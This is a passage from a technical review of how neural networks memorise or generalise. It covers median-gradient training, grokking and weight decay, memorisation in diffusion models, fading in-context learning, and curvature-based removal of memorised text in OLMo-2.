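Clipping requires a separate gradient for every example, which takes too much computation and memory for ImageNet. Zielinski and colleagues instead divided each batch into three smaller ones, averaged the gradients in each, and used the median of the three averages for each weight. If only one image pushes a weight, that push affects only one of the three averages, and the median discards it. A feature that many images share moves all three. In a real network, most images push most weights at least slightly, so the median can only weaken pushes that come from a single image, whereas in the toy data it removes them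 exactly.

Chatterjee and Zielinski applied this method to ResNet-50 in 2022, with 256 images in each small batch. For comparison, they trained the same network with the average of the three gradients, which amounts to ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The gap in the table is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training images | Gap with the average | Gap with the median | What the network learned with the median |
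|---|---|---|---|
| All real | 47.15 | 43.34 | Almost all the images, slightly more slowly |
| Half replaced by random pixels | 77.13 | 25.90 | The real images but not the random ones |
| All replaced by random pixels | Memorised the training set | No memorisation | Nothing |

The middle row is the strongest evidence that weak pushes cause memorisation. The network learned both halves of the data almost equally well with the average, but with the median it learned only the half in which the images had something in common.

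But the gap shrank almost entirely because the network did not fit the random images, rather than because it became much better at classifying new photographs. With the average, training accuracy was about 100%, so test accuracy must have been about 23%. With the median, training accuracy was just under 50%, so test accuracy was at most about 24%. This agrees with the models of benign overfitting.

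Zielinski and colleagues also checked whether the median itself made the difference. One of their methods took the median of the current batch gradient and the two before it, which added less than 1% to the running time. On ImageNet with half the labels randomised, a ResNet-18 trained this way learned the correctly labelled images but not the mislabelled ones. When they replaced the median with the average of the same three gradients, the network memorised the wrong labels as usual, so reusing old gradients was not what prevented memorisation.

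These methods could also prevent a network from learning rare features. In the earlier cow example, 20 of 1,000 photographs show a left-facing cow, so a batch of 100 contains about two of them. If c is 4, clipping would usually remove their push on a weight that only they affect, just as it removes the push from a wrong label. Taking the median of three batches of 256 is less likely to remove this push, because each batch would contain about five left-facing cows. Either method would stop the network from learning a view that appears in only one photograph.

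Some ordinary regularisers may work partly in the same way. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout could greatly slow a network's memorisation of random labels without lowering its accuracy on real images. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step, and Chatterjee and Zielinski suggest that only a push from many examples is strong enough to overcome this pull.

### Easy and hard images

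Arpit and colleagues suggested that networks learn some examples early because those examples fit simple patterns. Chatterjee and Zielinski objected that this does not explain what makes a pattern simple. They proposed that an example is easy when its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradients of many other examples, so that most training steps help to fit it.

To test this, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times from different random weights, stopping each time at 50% training accuracy, and counted how often each image was misclassified. If every image had an independent 50% chance of being classified correctly in each run, about 5,000 of the 1.28 million images would have been right all eight times, and about 5,000 wrong all eight times. The actual numbers were 252,186 and 248,551.

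They drew 550,000 easy images from those with at most three errors and 550,000 hard ones from those with at least five. They used 500,000 images from each group for training and the other 50,000 for testing. The easy images had much more coherent gradients, and a network trained on them had a smaller generalisation gap. Zielinski and colleagues had found the same difference in generalisation with a ResNet-18.

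A network trained on the hard images from this split classified only 17% of the easy test images correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other easy images. This is evidence against the idea that gradient descent learns simple rules first and complicated ones later. On that view, easy images lie far from the boundary between classes, where a simple rule can separate them, and hard images lie close to it. A network that had learned the boundary from hard images should then have little trouble with easy ones.

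This result fits the view that easy images share features that the hard images mostly lack, and it is evidence against the view that easy images are merely the ones far from the boundary. Wrong or ambiguous labels may explain some of the difference, since images with such labels are hard for networks and training on them gives little useful information about the easy ones.

Chatterjee and Zielinski tested whether easy images are quicker to learn regardless of what else is in the dataset. They trained AlexNet on one image at a time, using 500 images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly in all eight runs and 500 that it had misclassified in all eight. AlexNet needed an average of 43.12 steps for an easy image and 40.76 for a hard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. AlexNet does learn the easy images earlier when it trains on the whole of ImageNet. Chatterjee and Zielinski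 concluded that an image is easy or hard only because of the other examples in the training set.

That conclusion is probably too strong. A network trained on a single image can fit it by giving every input the same label, without using any pattern in the image. The test therefore rules out a large difference in how strongly single images push the weights, but it could easily miss a difference in how complicated their patterns are.

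There is other evidence that the image alone does not determine how hard it is to learn. Chatterjee and Zielinski point to experiments from 2018 and 2019 in which specially chosen starting weights made normally easy examples much harder to learn and worsened generalisation. The images and their patterns had not changed, so the difference must have come from how the network initially responded to them.

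### Learning time as a sign of memorisation

If a network learns an image early because many others share its features, leaving that image out of training should make little difference. Images with high memorisation scores should therefore tend to be learned late. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) tested this on 150 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images. It recorded the training step after which the network always classified each image correctly, and this step closely tracked the image's memorisation score.

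Learning time takes much less computation to measure than the memorisation score. In *Towards Memorization Estimation*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) used a related measure, cumulative sample loss, which is the loss on one training example added up over training. An image that the network learns late keeps a high loss for longer, so its total is higher. They derived mathematical links between this total, learning time and memorisation, and reported that the total was about 10,000 times faster to compute than the memorisation score.

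*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, which the same team (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues) presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes a measure that takes even less computation. This measure, the cumulative sample gradient, adds up the gradient of the loss on an image with respect to the image's pixels over the course of training. The pixel gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the image, whereas the per-example gradients that make up a training step are taken with respect to the network's weights. Computing the pixel gradient during training adds almost no extra work.

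Ravikumar and colleagues found that networks tended to learn highly memorised images later than less memorised ones, and that the new measure correlated strongly with the memorisation score. They also proved that memorisation and learning time each limit how large the measure can be. These results are consistent with the shared-features account but do not test the cause it proposes, because a network could also learn an image late if the image's features were common but complicated.

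The pixel gradients rose, peaked and declined during training, and the norm of the network's weights did the same at the same times. Ravikumar and colleagues therefore suggest stopping when this norm peaks, which requires no held-out data. With this early stop, their measure was up to 100,000 times faster to compute than the memorisation score and about ten times faster than cumulative sample loss. It was also among the best methods for finding mislabelled images.

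## Is the shared pattern always learned first?

In most of the image experiments so far, networks fitted what their examples had in common before they memorised the rest. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that networks learning arithmetic memorised their training examples before they learned the shared pattern.

A small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, had to fill in the gaps in a table of arithmetic modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 is 13. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. Its attention layers let each position in a sequence use information from the others.

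In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the 9,312 division equations. It fitted nearly all of the training half within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get those equations right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking.

The delay depends on the amount of data. For another operation, combining rearrangements of five objects, each 1% cut in the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50% when the networks trained on 25–30% of the table. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and test equations rose at closer to the same time. For some formulas, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

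### A shared solution that is slow to assemble

Networks that have grokked modular addition represent each number as an angle on each of a few circles. Adding two numbers then becomes adding their angles. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches the modulus. The same circles work for every equation, so all the examples share this solution.

However, the network cannot use it at the start of training. In a full addition table modulo 97, 97 equations begin with the number 60, and each possible answer appears exactly once among them. The same holds for every other number in either position, so neither number alone gives any information about the answer. In the toy model, the shared feature was one of the inputs, so every example pushed its weight the same way from the first step. In modular addition, the pushes on the weights for a single symbol largely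 cancel until the network has begun to form the circles.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues proved a related limit in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) for the lazy regime, where a network's features stay almost fixed. No model that treats all the symbols alike can generalise well in this regime unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of all possible equations. In their experiments, networks left the lazy regime only after overfitting.

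The claim that weights on shared features grow faster concerns features that the network can already compute, so grokking does not contradict it. But grokking does limit what the claim can predict, because a network can take a thousand times longer to learn a pattern that applies to every training example than to memorize the examples.

This defence would be circular if the only evidence that a pattern was hard to assemble was that the network learned it late. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, provide a more independent test. They usually gave each number its own input, but in one experiment they represented each number with a random code of 14 binary digits. This kept the rule the same but made the equations harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together, so the order also depends on how easily a network can memorise.

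### Circuit efficiency and weight decay

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, compare two circuits to explain why a network changes its solution when it already fits the training data. These circuits are mechanisms inside the network, one memorising and one generalising, that each produce the right training answers. A circuit is more efficient if it needs smaller weights to produce equally large outputs. Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and weight decay then favours a gradual shift to the generalising circuit.

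The toy model shows how this works. Suppose it starts from the memorised solution, with private weights of 1 and a shared weight of 0, and the loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. Raising the shared weight while lowering every private weight by the same amount does not affect the outputs, so only the penalty drives this change. For a small λ, the shared weight after t steps is about

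c = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−ηλt))

With a step size η of 0.1, the shared weight gets halfway to 0.8 in about 700 steps when λ is 0.01 and about 7,000 when λ is 0.001. The toy model changes gradually, without the sudden jump in accuracy that real networks show. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the same dependence on 1/(ηλ) for linear models in general and extends it to nonlinear networks near a solution.

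In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), transformers that learned modular addition and multiplication together behaved much like this. The table gives the average step at which test accuracy on addition reached 90%.

| Weight decay | Steps to 90% test accuracy | Steps × weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
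| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | Never reached | – |

The product in the last column is roughly constant for weight decays between 0.1 and 0.5, as Kim's formula predicts.

Too much weight decay prevents learning. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network of about 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0.

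### A critical number of examples

Efficiency also depends on the size of the training set. In the toy model, purely memorising m examples requires a sum of squared weights of m, while relying only on the shared feature requires a sum of 1 for any m. Varma and colleagues made a similar prediction for real networks and tested it on addition modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks that memorised random labels needed larger weights to produce the same outputs, while networks that had learned the general rule did not.

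Memorising should therefore be the more efficient solution below some critical training-set size. If so, a network that has already learned the rule should lose it when it continues training on too few equations. Varma and colleagues confirmed this and called it ungrokking. Their networks had perfect test accuracy after training on the full table, but further training on a small enough part of it reduced that accuracy almost to zero. The strength of the weight decay barely affected the size at which this happened.

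Near the critical size, the two circuits can coexist. Of 200 runs, each trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible equations, at least six ended with middling test accuracy.

Ungrokking is harder than grokking to reconcile with a general preference for shared patterns. The network had already learned the general rule, so the slowness of learning it cannot explain why the network went back to memorising. With so few examples, the general rule required larger weights than memorising did.

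### Grokking without weight decay

This explanation depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues used none in their division run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete and suggest the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect. In the toy model with the logistic loss, for example, memorised solutions drift very slowly towards the shared one even without a penalty.

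Many networks fail to grok without weight decay. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five runs without it on addition modulo 31 generalised within 15,000 epochs, but every run with a small amount of weight decay did.

Prieto and colleagues traced many of these failures to rounding errors. Once a network fits its training set, most of the gradient scales up its outputs, which lowers the cross-entropy loss but doesn't change its answers. Eventually the output for the right answer exceeds the others by so much that the computer rounds the loss to zero, and part of the gradient disappears.

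Prieto and colleagues prevented this by replacing the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 then grokked without any regulariser. Their weights grew substantially in the process, so grokking does not require weights to shrink. In another experiment, the team removed the part of the gradient that only scales the outputs, and the networks generalised with almost no delay.

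In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) kept the usual loss but computed it without the rounding error. They trained networks without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard computation, test accuracy reached 61%, then fell to 23% when the rounding error set in. With the corrected computation, it kept rising to 85%. The correction also made networks with weight decay grok faster.

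Weight decay seems to matter less once a network has generalised. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes a network that had grokked a task about nested brackets. Removing weight decay at that point lowered its accuracy by only 0.009.

### Diffusion models memorise later when they have more data

Image generators usually learn in the opposite order. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. To train one, engineers add noise to training images and have the network predict the noise. A network that minimised this training loss perfectly could only reproduce its training images, so a large enough model should memorise them if trained for long enough.

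Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when diffusion models memorise training images. They trained networks with four million weights on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels. At various points in training, they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

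Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, however many training images there were. Memorised images began to appear only after about 300 steps per training image, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. The two times coincide at about 330 images. With more images than that, engineers can stop training after quality levels off but before the model starts copying its training images.

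The delay still grew in proportion to the number of images when Bonnaire and colleagues used every image at every training step. This means the growth can't be explained just by the network seeing each image less often, as it does when the training set is larger and the batches are small.

The toy model has the same property. With m examples, the error they share shrinks m + 1 times as fast as the rest. With a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the shared error halves in about seven steps and the rest in about 6,900. Doubling the number of examples doubles the halving time for the rest but doesn't change it for the shared error.

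Bonnaire and colleagues found a similar separation in a simplified diffusion model in which only the last layer learns. They suggest that the separation arises in real networks because networks learn smooth functions before jagged ones, and fitting each training image exactly requires a jagged function. So although the shared-features account would predict the linear scaling, the scaling does not rule out an explanation based on simplicity.

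Wider networks reached both stages sooner, with the time to each inversely proportional to width. With enough images for a given network size, memorisation should never occur, because the network cannot represent every image separately. The experiments covered only networks with one to 16 million weights.

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (October 2026) reported measurements on CelebA. A model trained on 128 images memorised them, while one trained on 10,240 generalised first and began to memorise after about 100,000 steps. At 300 steps per image, memorisation would have begun after about three million steps, so the 300-step figure evidently depends on the training setup. Two dataset sizes are too few to test whether the delay grows linearly.

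They also trained models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images. By about a million steps, all except the model trained on 4,096 images were producing only memorised images. Their loss on held-out images was still falling, so that loss alone would not have revealed the memorisation.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to use new information in its input without changing its weights. For example, a model might see a few labelled pictures and then label another one correctly. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that this ability can disappear if training continues long enough.

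Each input contained eight labelled handwritten characters, three of them from the same class as a final character that the network had to classify. The network could copy the label from a matching character, which works for every class, or memorise the label of each of the 1,600 classes. To see which it was doing, Singh and colleagues gave the characters new random labels, so that only copying could work.

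Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then gradually declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, but most of these ran for 50 million. With more classes, the peak was higher and the decline slower, even when the total number of character images stayed the same. Singh and colleagues called the decline the opposite of grokking.

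Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a similar task in a one-layer transformer and explained the outcome by how fast the network memorised compared with how fast it learned to copy. The time needed to memorise K items grew as about K^0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. The time needed to learn copying did not depend on K, except that memorising removed the error that drove this learning, so a network that finished memorising first never learned to copy.

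The threshold was about 10,000 items. Near it, some runs learned to copy and others memorised, depending on their random starting weights. The networks had enough capacity to memorise every item even when the number of items was some way above the threshold, so a lack of capacity could not explain the switch from memorising to copying.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tested this explanation by changing the speeds. Their sequences came from K random processes, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. A network could either estimate these probabilities from the current sequence or identify the process that produced it and use the probabilities memorised for that process.

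| Number of processes | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | To recall memorised probabilities |
| About 94 to 7,000 | To estimate them, and later to recall them |
| Above about 7,000 | To estimate them, apparently for good |

Slowing only the estimating circuit roughly doubled the first threshold. Helping the network memorise, by telling it which process had produced each sequence, raised that threshold about tenfold. These interventions are good evidence that relative speed determines the first threshold. The second threshold seems to depend on how many processes the network can store, although Gibson and colleagues had to extrapolate that threshold's value. They point out that diffusion models show the same sequence of stages.

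Networks between the thresholds eventually switch to recalling the exact probabilities because this gives a lower training loss than estimating them from a short sequence. Where copying and memorising both solve the task, regularisation can determine which one lasts. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on all the weights seemed to prevent copying from declining. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, copying faded when the penalty was much heavier on the attention weights that did the copying than on the weights that memorised.

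### When repetition helps

Memorisation can also help a general mechanism develop. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that in-context learning shares some circuits with the strategy that later replaces it. In their setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself and appeared only because the other strategy was slowly developing at the same time.

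Very common items may have a similar effect. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the field, describes experiments in which networks learned a general mechanism faster when the data included "celebrity" entities that occurred often, or examples that the experimenters deliberately repeated. One such mechanism was an attention pattern that picks out a few relevant positions, which the network also needed for less common items. This is possibly because repeated examples push the mechanism's weights in a consistent direction, so it forms sooner and can then be used for everything else. The overview gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how large the effect is.

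Too much repetition can have the opposite result. In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues varied how unevenly the character classes occurred. When the second most common class was half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, in-context learning emerged much later but faded slowly. When the frequencies fell with the square of the rank, in-context learning never emerged, presumably because memorising a few classes was enough for most of the training data.

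### What decides the order

The order depends on whether the network can learn the shared solution before it memorises most of the examples. More examples usually make memorising slower. On arithmetic tasks they also make generalising faster, which is why grokking is most pronounced when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalise. A shared solution that is harder to learn gives the network more time to memorise the examples first.

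The starting weights can reverse the order even when the data stay the same. Varma and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which very large starting weights produced grokking on tasks other than arithmetic. The networks memorised quickly, and regularisation then took a long time to shrink their weights. Varma and colleagues also simulated a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, each with a strength equal to the product of two factors. The simulation showed grokking when the generalising circuit had the smaller starting factor, but the delay disappeared when the two circuits started equal.

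A network can later lose the solution it learned second. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay can grok and then lose their ability to generalise. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), fully connected networks generalised within about a million steps, but after about 10 million steps their test accuracy had fallen. With a weight decay of 0.01, it fell much less.

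## Where in a trained network's weights do shared and memorised patterns sit?

The shared and memorised parts of a solution are easy to tell apart in the toy model because each feature has its own weight. In a real network, each weight contributes to many patterns, so researchers look for directions, which are combinations of changes to many weights. One way to sort these directions is by loss curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in that direction.

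### Sharp alone, flat on average

Suppose the toy model fits its training examples perfectly, and we then change the shared weight by a small amount δ. Every output changes by δ, so the loss on every example rises by δ²/2. Changing the first private weight by δ has the same effect on the first example but none on the others. The curvature is the number that multiplies δ²/2.

| Loss | Curvature along the shared weight | Curvature along the first private weight |
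|---|---|---|
| First example only | 1 | 1 |
| Average over 4 examples | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average over 1,000 examples | 1 | 0.001 |

When features differ in size, the average curvature of the loss along a feature's weight is the fraction of examples that contain the feature times the feature's squared size. In a linear model, this product also determines how fast the weight grows. For the 1,000 photographs in the cow example, the average curvature is 0.48 for the right-facing view, 0.02 for the left-facing view and about 0.024 for the speckle in a single photograph. For the loss on one photograph of a cow alone, the curvature is 1 for the view and 24 for the speckle. The loss on a memorised photograph can therefore curve sharply along the direction that stores it, even though the average loss is almost flat along that direction.

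In a linear model, the speckle has this curvature whether or not the model has memorised it. In a two-layer network, each weight is a product of two factors, and the curvature along one factor is proportional to the square of the other. This curvature therefore stays close to zero until the network has learned to respond to the speckle.

Experiments on single images are consistent with the first half of this account. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss curves with respect to an image's pixels rather than the network's weights. They gave 1% of the MNIST digits wrong labels and trained a network until it fitted them all. The wrongly labelled digits had some of the highest curvatures in the dataset. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the curvatures also resembled Feldman and Zhang's memorisation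 scores, with cosine similarities of 0.82 and 0.72, where 1 would mean the two were proportional. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proved an upper limit on an example's memorisation score that rises linearly with this curvature.

Averaging curvature hides memorisation only when the curvature is measured along a fixed direction. Sule and colleagues averaged the amount of curvature around each training image, whatever its direction. They trained one diffusion model on 1,024 ImageNet images and another on the same set without the ten most memorised. The second model memorised less, and its average curvature was lower throughout training.

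### The Fisher information

For a real network, researchers often estimate curvature from the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when its weights move. It is a matrix with one row and one column per weight, and it is an average over the n examples:

F = (1/n) × [F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ]

Multiplying the gradient of a label's log-probability by its own transpose gives a matrix. Fᵢ is the average of these matrices over all possible labels for example i, weighted by the probabilities the network gives the labels, so computing it requires no true labels. For a network trained with cross-entropy, F equals the average curvature the loss would have if the labels were drawn from the network's predicted probabilities.

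Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, explain why this average should separate the two kinds of pattern. Directions that many examples use add up in the average, while a direction that only one example uses shrinks by a factor of about n. These private directions are diluted but don't cancel, because contributions to the Fisher information are never negative, unlike the opposite pushes that cancel in the average gradient.

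### Removing the flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this idea to remove memorised text from OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters and public training data. They edited only its MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position in a text separately. The method has four steps:

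1. Run about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text through the model. For each weight matrix, record the signals that enter it and the gradients at its output.
2. Average the products of all pairs of signals to get a matrix A, and do the same with the gradients to get a matrix G. An approximation called K-FAC combines A and G to estimate the Fisher information, which would be far too large to compute in full.
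3. Find the eigenvectors of A and G. Each eigenvector of G, with eigenvalue λ, forms a component of the weight matrix together with each eigenvector of A, with eigenvalue μ. The estimated curvature of that component is λμ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. For OLMo-2 7B, the share was 60% in layers 23 to 25.

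In the toy model with one wrong label, such an edit can correct the sign of the output for the mislabelled example. The model's shared weight is 0.4, and its private weights are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −1.4. The direction with the highest average curvature changes the shared weight four times as much as each private one. Keeping only the part of the solution along this direction leaves the shared weight at 0.4 and sets every private weight to 0.1. The output for the mislabelled example changes from −1 to 0.5, which has the sign of its true label, and the output for a new example stays at 0.4.

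Before editing OLMo, Merullo and colleagues checked whether the flat components responded more strongly to memorised passages than to other text. At layer 22, the flatter half of the components did, by about 23%, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

They then tested recitation by giving the model the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested famous quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The table compares their edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses a list of passages to forget to learn which weights to switch off. That list did not include the quotations. Truncation by size drops the smallest components of a weight matrix without considering curvature. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

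| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Truncation by size | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The curvature edit does not need a list of passages to forget, although Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

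Truncation by size did almost as well, so the result for this model is not strong evidence that curvature is the best way to find memorised text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components may happen to line up with the high-curvature ones, but they did not test this directly. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, where it reduced recitation of quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for truncation.

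It also did better in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised, where the edit kept 75% of the curvature in the first and last MLP blocks.

| Vision transformer | Memorised labels still predicted | True labels predicted for the same images | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
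| Truncation by size | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

As in the toy model, removing the flat directions often made the network predict a mislabelled image's true label. The network had learned enough from the correctly labelled images to classify the mislabelled ones, but the memorised labels had overridden what it learned. The same network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2% on the validation images, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

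### Logic, facts and sums

The edit affected some of the language model's other abilities much more than others.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts, without the text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

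The edited model's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with words such as "and" and "not", but fell from 67.5% to 44.7% on a set of school-level word problems. In one of these problems, it correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same words as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues found that tasks whose signals relied more on the flat components tended to lose more accuracy.

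A fact such as the capital of France lies between a memorised passage and a general mechanism, because the model can use it in new sentences, but only when the topic is France. Common facts appear in more training examples, so they should have higher average curvature and survive the edit better. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation, ranked roughly by how often their two parts occur together. Accuracy changed by a few percentage points at most on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive.

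The ranking came from a related model with different training data, so it is only approximate. The pattern still matches what we would expect from the cow example. The left-facing view is slightly flatter than the speckle in one photograph, so an edit that removed the speckle would remove the view too. A flat direction may hold a rare feature rather than a memorised example.

Arithmetic could be flat because the model has memorised individual sums, or because it has a mechanism that works for all sums but that it does not use for most text. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which was true of OLMo, but studies of other language models favour the second explanation.

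In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four models, including Llama3-8B, and found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for most of the arithmetic. Each neuron typically responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made those answers more likely. Several such neurons together produced the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used neither a single general algorithm nor memorised sums.

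*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a more unified mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. A group of 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, helps both to add ordinary numbers and to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal signals from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases. To steer the answers through the number signals alone, they had to make those signals many times stronger than usual, so the signals may not be the whole mechanism.

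*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) likewise found a compact set of neurons that handled arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. But models don't always use the same mechanism when the format changes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tested 13 models. Their median accuracy was 87.4% for sums written in digits and 36.4% for sums written in English words. Models whose circuits for the two formats overlapped more tended to be more accurate on the English sums, with a correlation of 0.75.

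In these models, much of the arithmetic depends on a few neurons that are used for many different sums. If OLMo-2 works the same way, its arithmetic is a shared mechanism with a narrow use, and its curvature looks low because it is averaged over so much text without sums. Nobody has yet tested this by computing OLMo-2's curvature on arithmetic alone.

### Layers differ

Bernstein and colleagues studied a network small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher information exactly. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a ResNet-20 until it fitted all the training data. Then, one layer at a time, they kept only the part of the layer's weights along the k directions with the highest Fisher information.

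In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training and test images, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on all three sets rose together as the number of directions increased, and no number of directions separated them. This agrees with Chatterjee and Zielinski's finding that even random images produced similar gradients in AlexNet's upper layers, though not in its first layer.

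Editing the last layer can still help in some networks, since Merullo and colleagues got their best results in the vision transformer by editing the first and last blocks together.

The memorised noise images evidently share some weights with one another. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine directions to which the network was most sensitive for a single noise image, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell to 75.6%, while accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images stayed at 100%.

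Memorised text may also depend on shared parts of a network. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that Pythia models could recite. At checkpoints saved during training, they simulated a training step that included each passage and measured how the passage and other text affected the loss on that passage.

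For memorised passages with at most five copies in the training data, updates from other text were roughly orthogonal to the passage's gradient, so they did little to erase the passage. Updates from other text did tend to erase memorised passages with more copies, which suggests that the model retained those because they recurred in training. But orthogonality alone does not make a model memorise a passage, because orthogonal updates were just as common for passages the models could not recite.

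Learning these passages changed weights throughout the network, especially in the lower layers and MLP blocks. Yet setting far less than 0.1% of the weights to zero, most of them in the attention layers, almost stopped recitation of the tested passages, with little effect on other text. In models with up to a billion parameters, it was enough to intervene on one attention head, a unit that moves information between positions. The simplest explanation is that the passages are stored separately but depend on a common mechanism for recall. Each group contained only 32 passages, so it is unclear how widely this applies.

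### The data behind the average

The Fisher information depends on which examples it is averaged over. Bernstein and colleagues trained another ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels and computed the Fisher information twice, once from correctly labelled images only and once from a sample of the whole training set. In one later layer, the first version separated the memorised labels clearly and often recovered the true ones, while the second separated them much less. When they edited all the layers together, only the version from correctly labelled images worked. This limits the method's use for cleaning up a network, since someone who knew which labels were correct could retrain the network on those images alone.

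They also measured how much each image contributed to each direction. CIFAR-10 images dominated the sharp directions and noise images the flat ones, but mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion everywhere. The toy model does the same, because the curvature depends only on an example's features, which a wrong label does not change. The edit can still remove the wrong label, because the curvature determines only the directions, and the memorised error is in how far the weights have moved along the flat ones.

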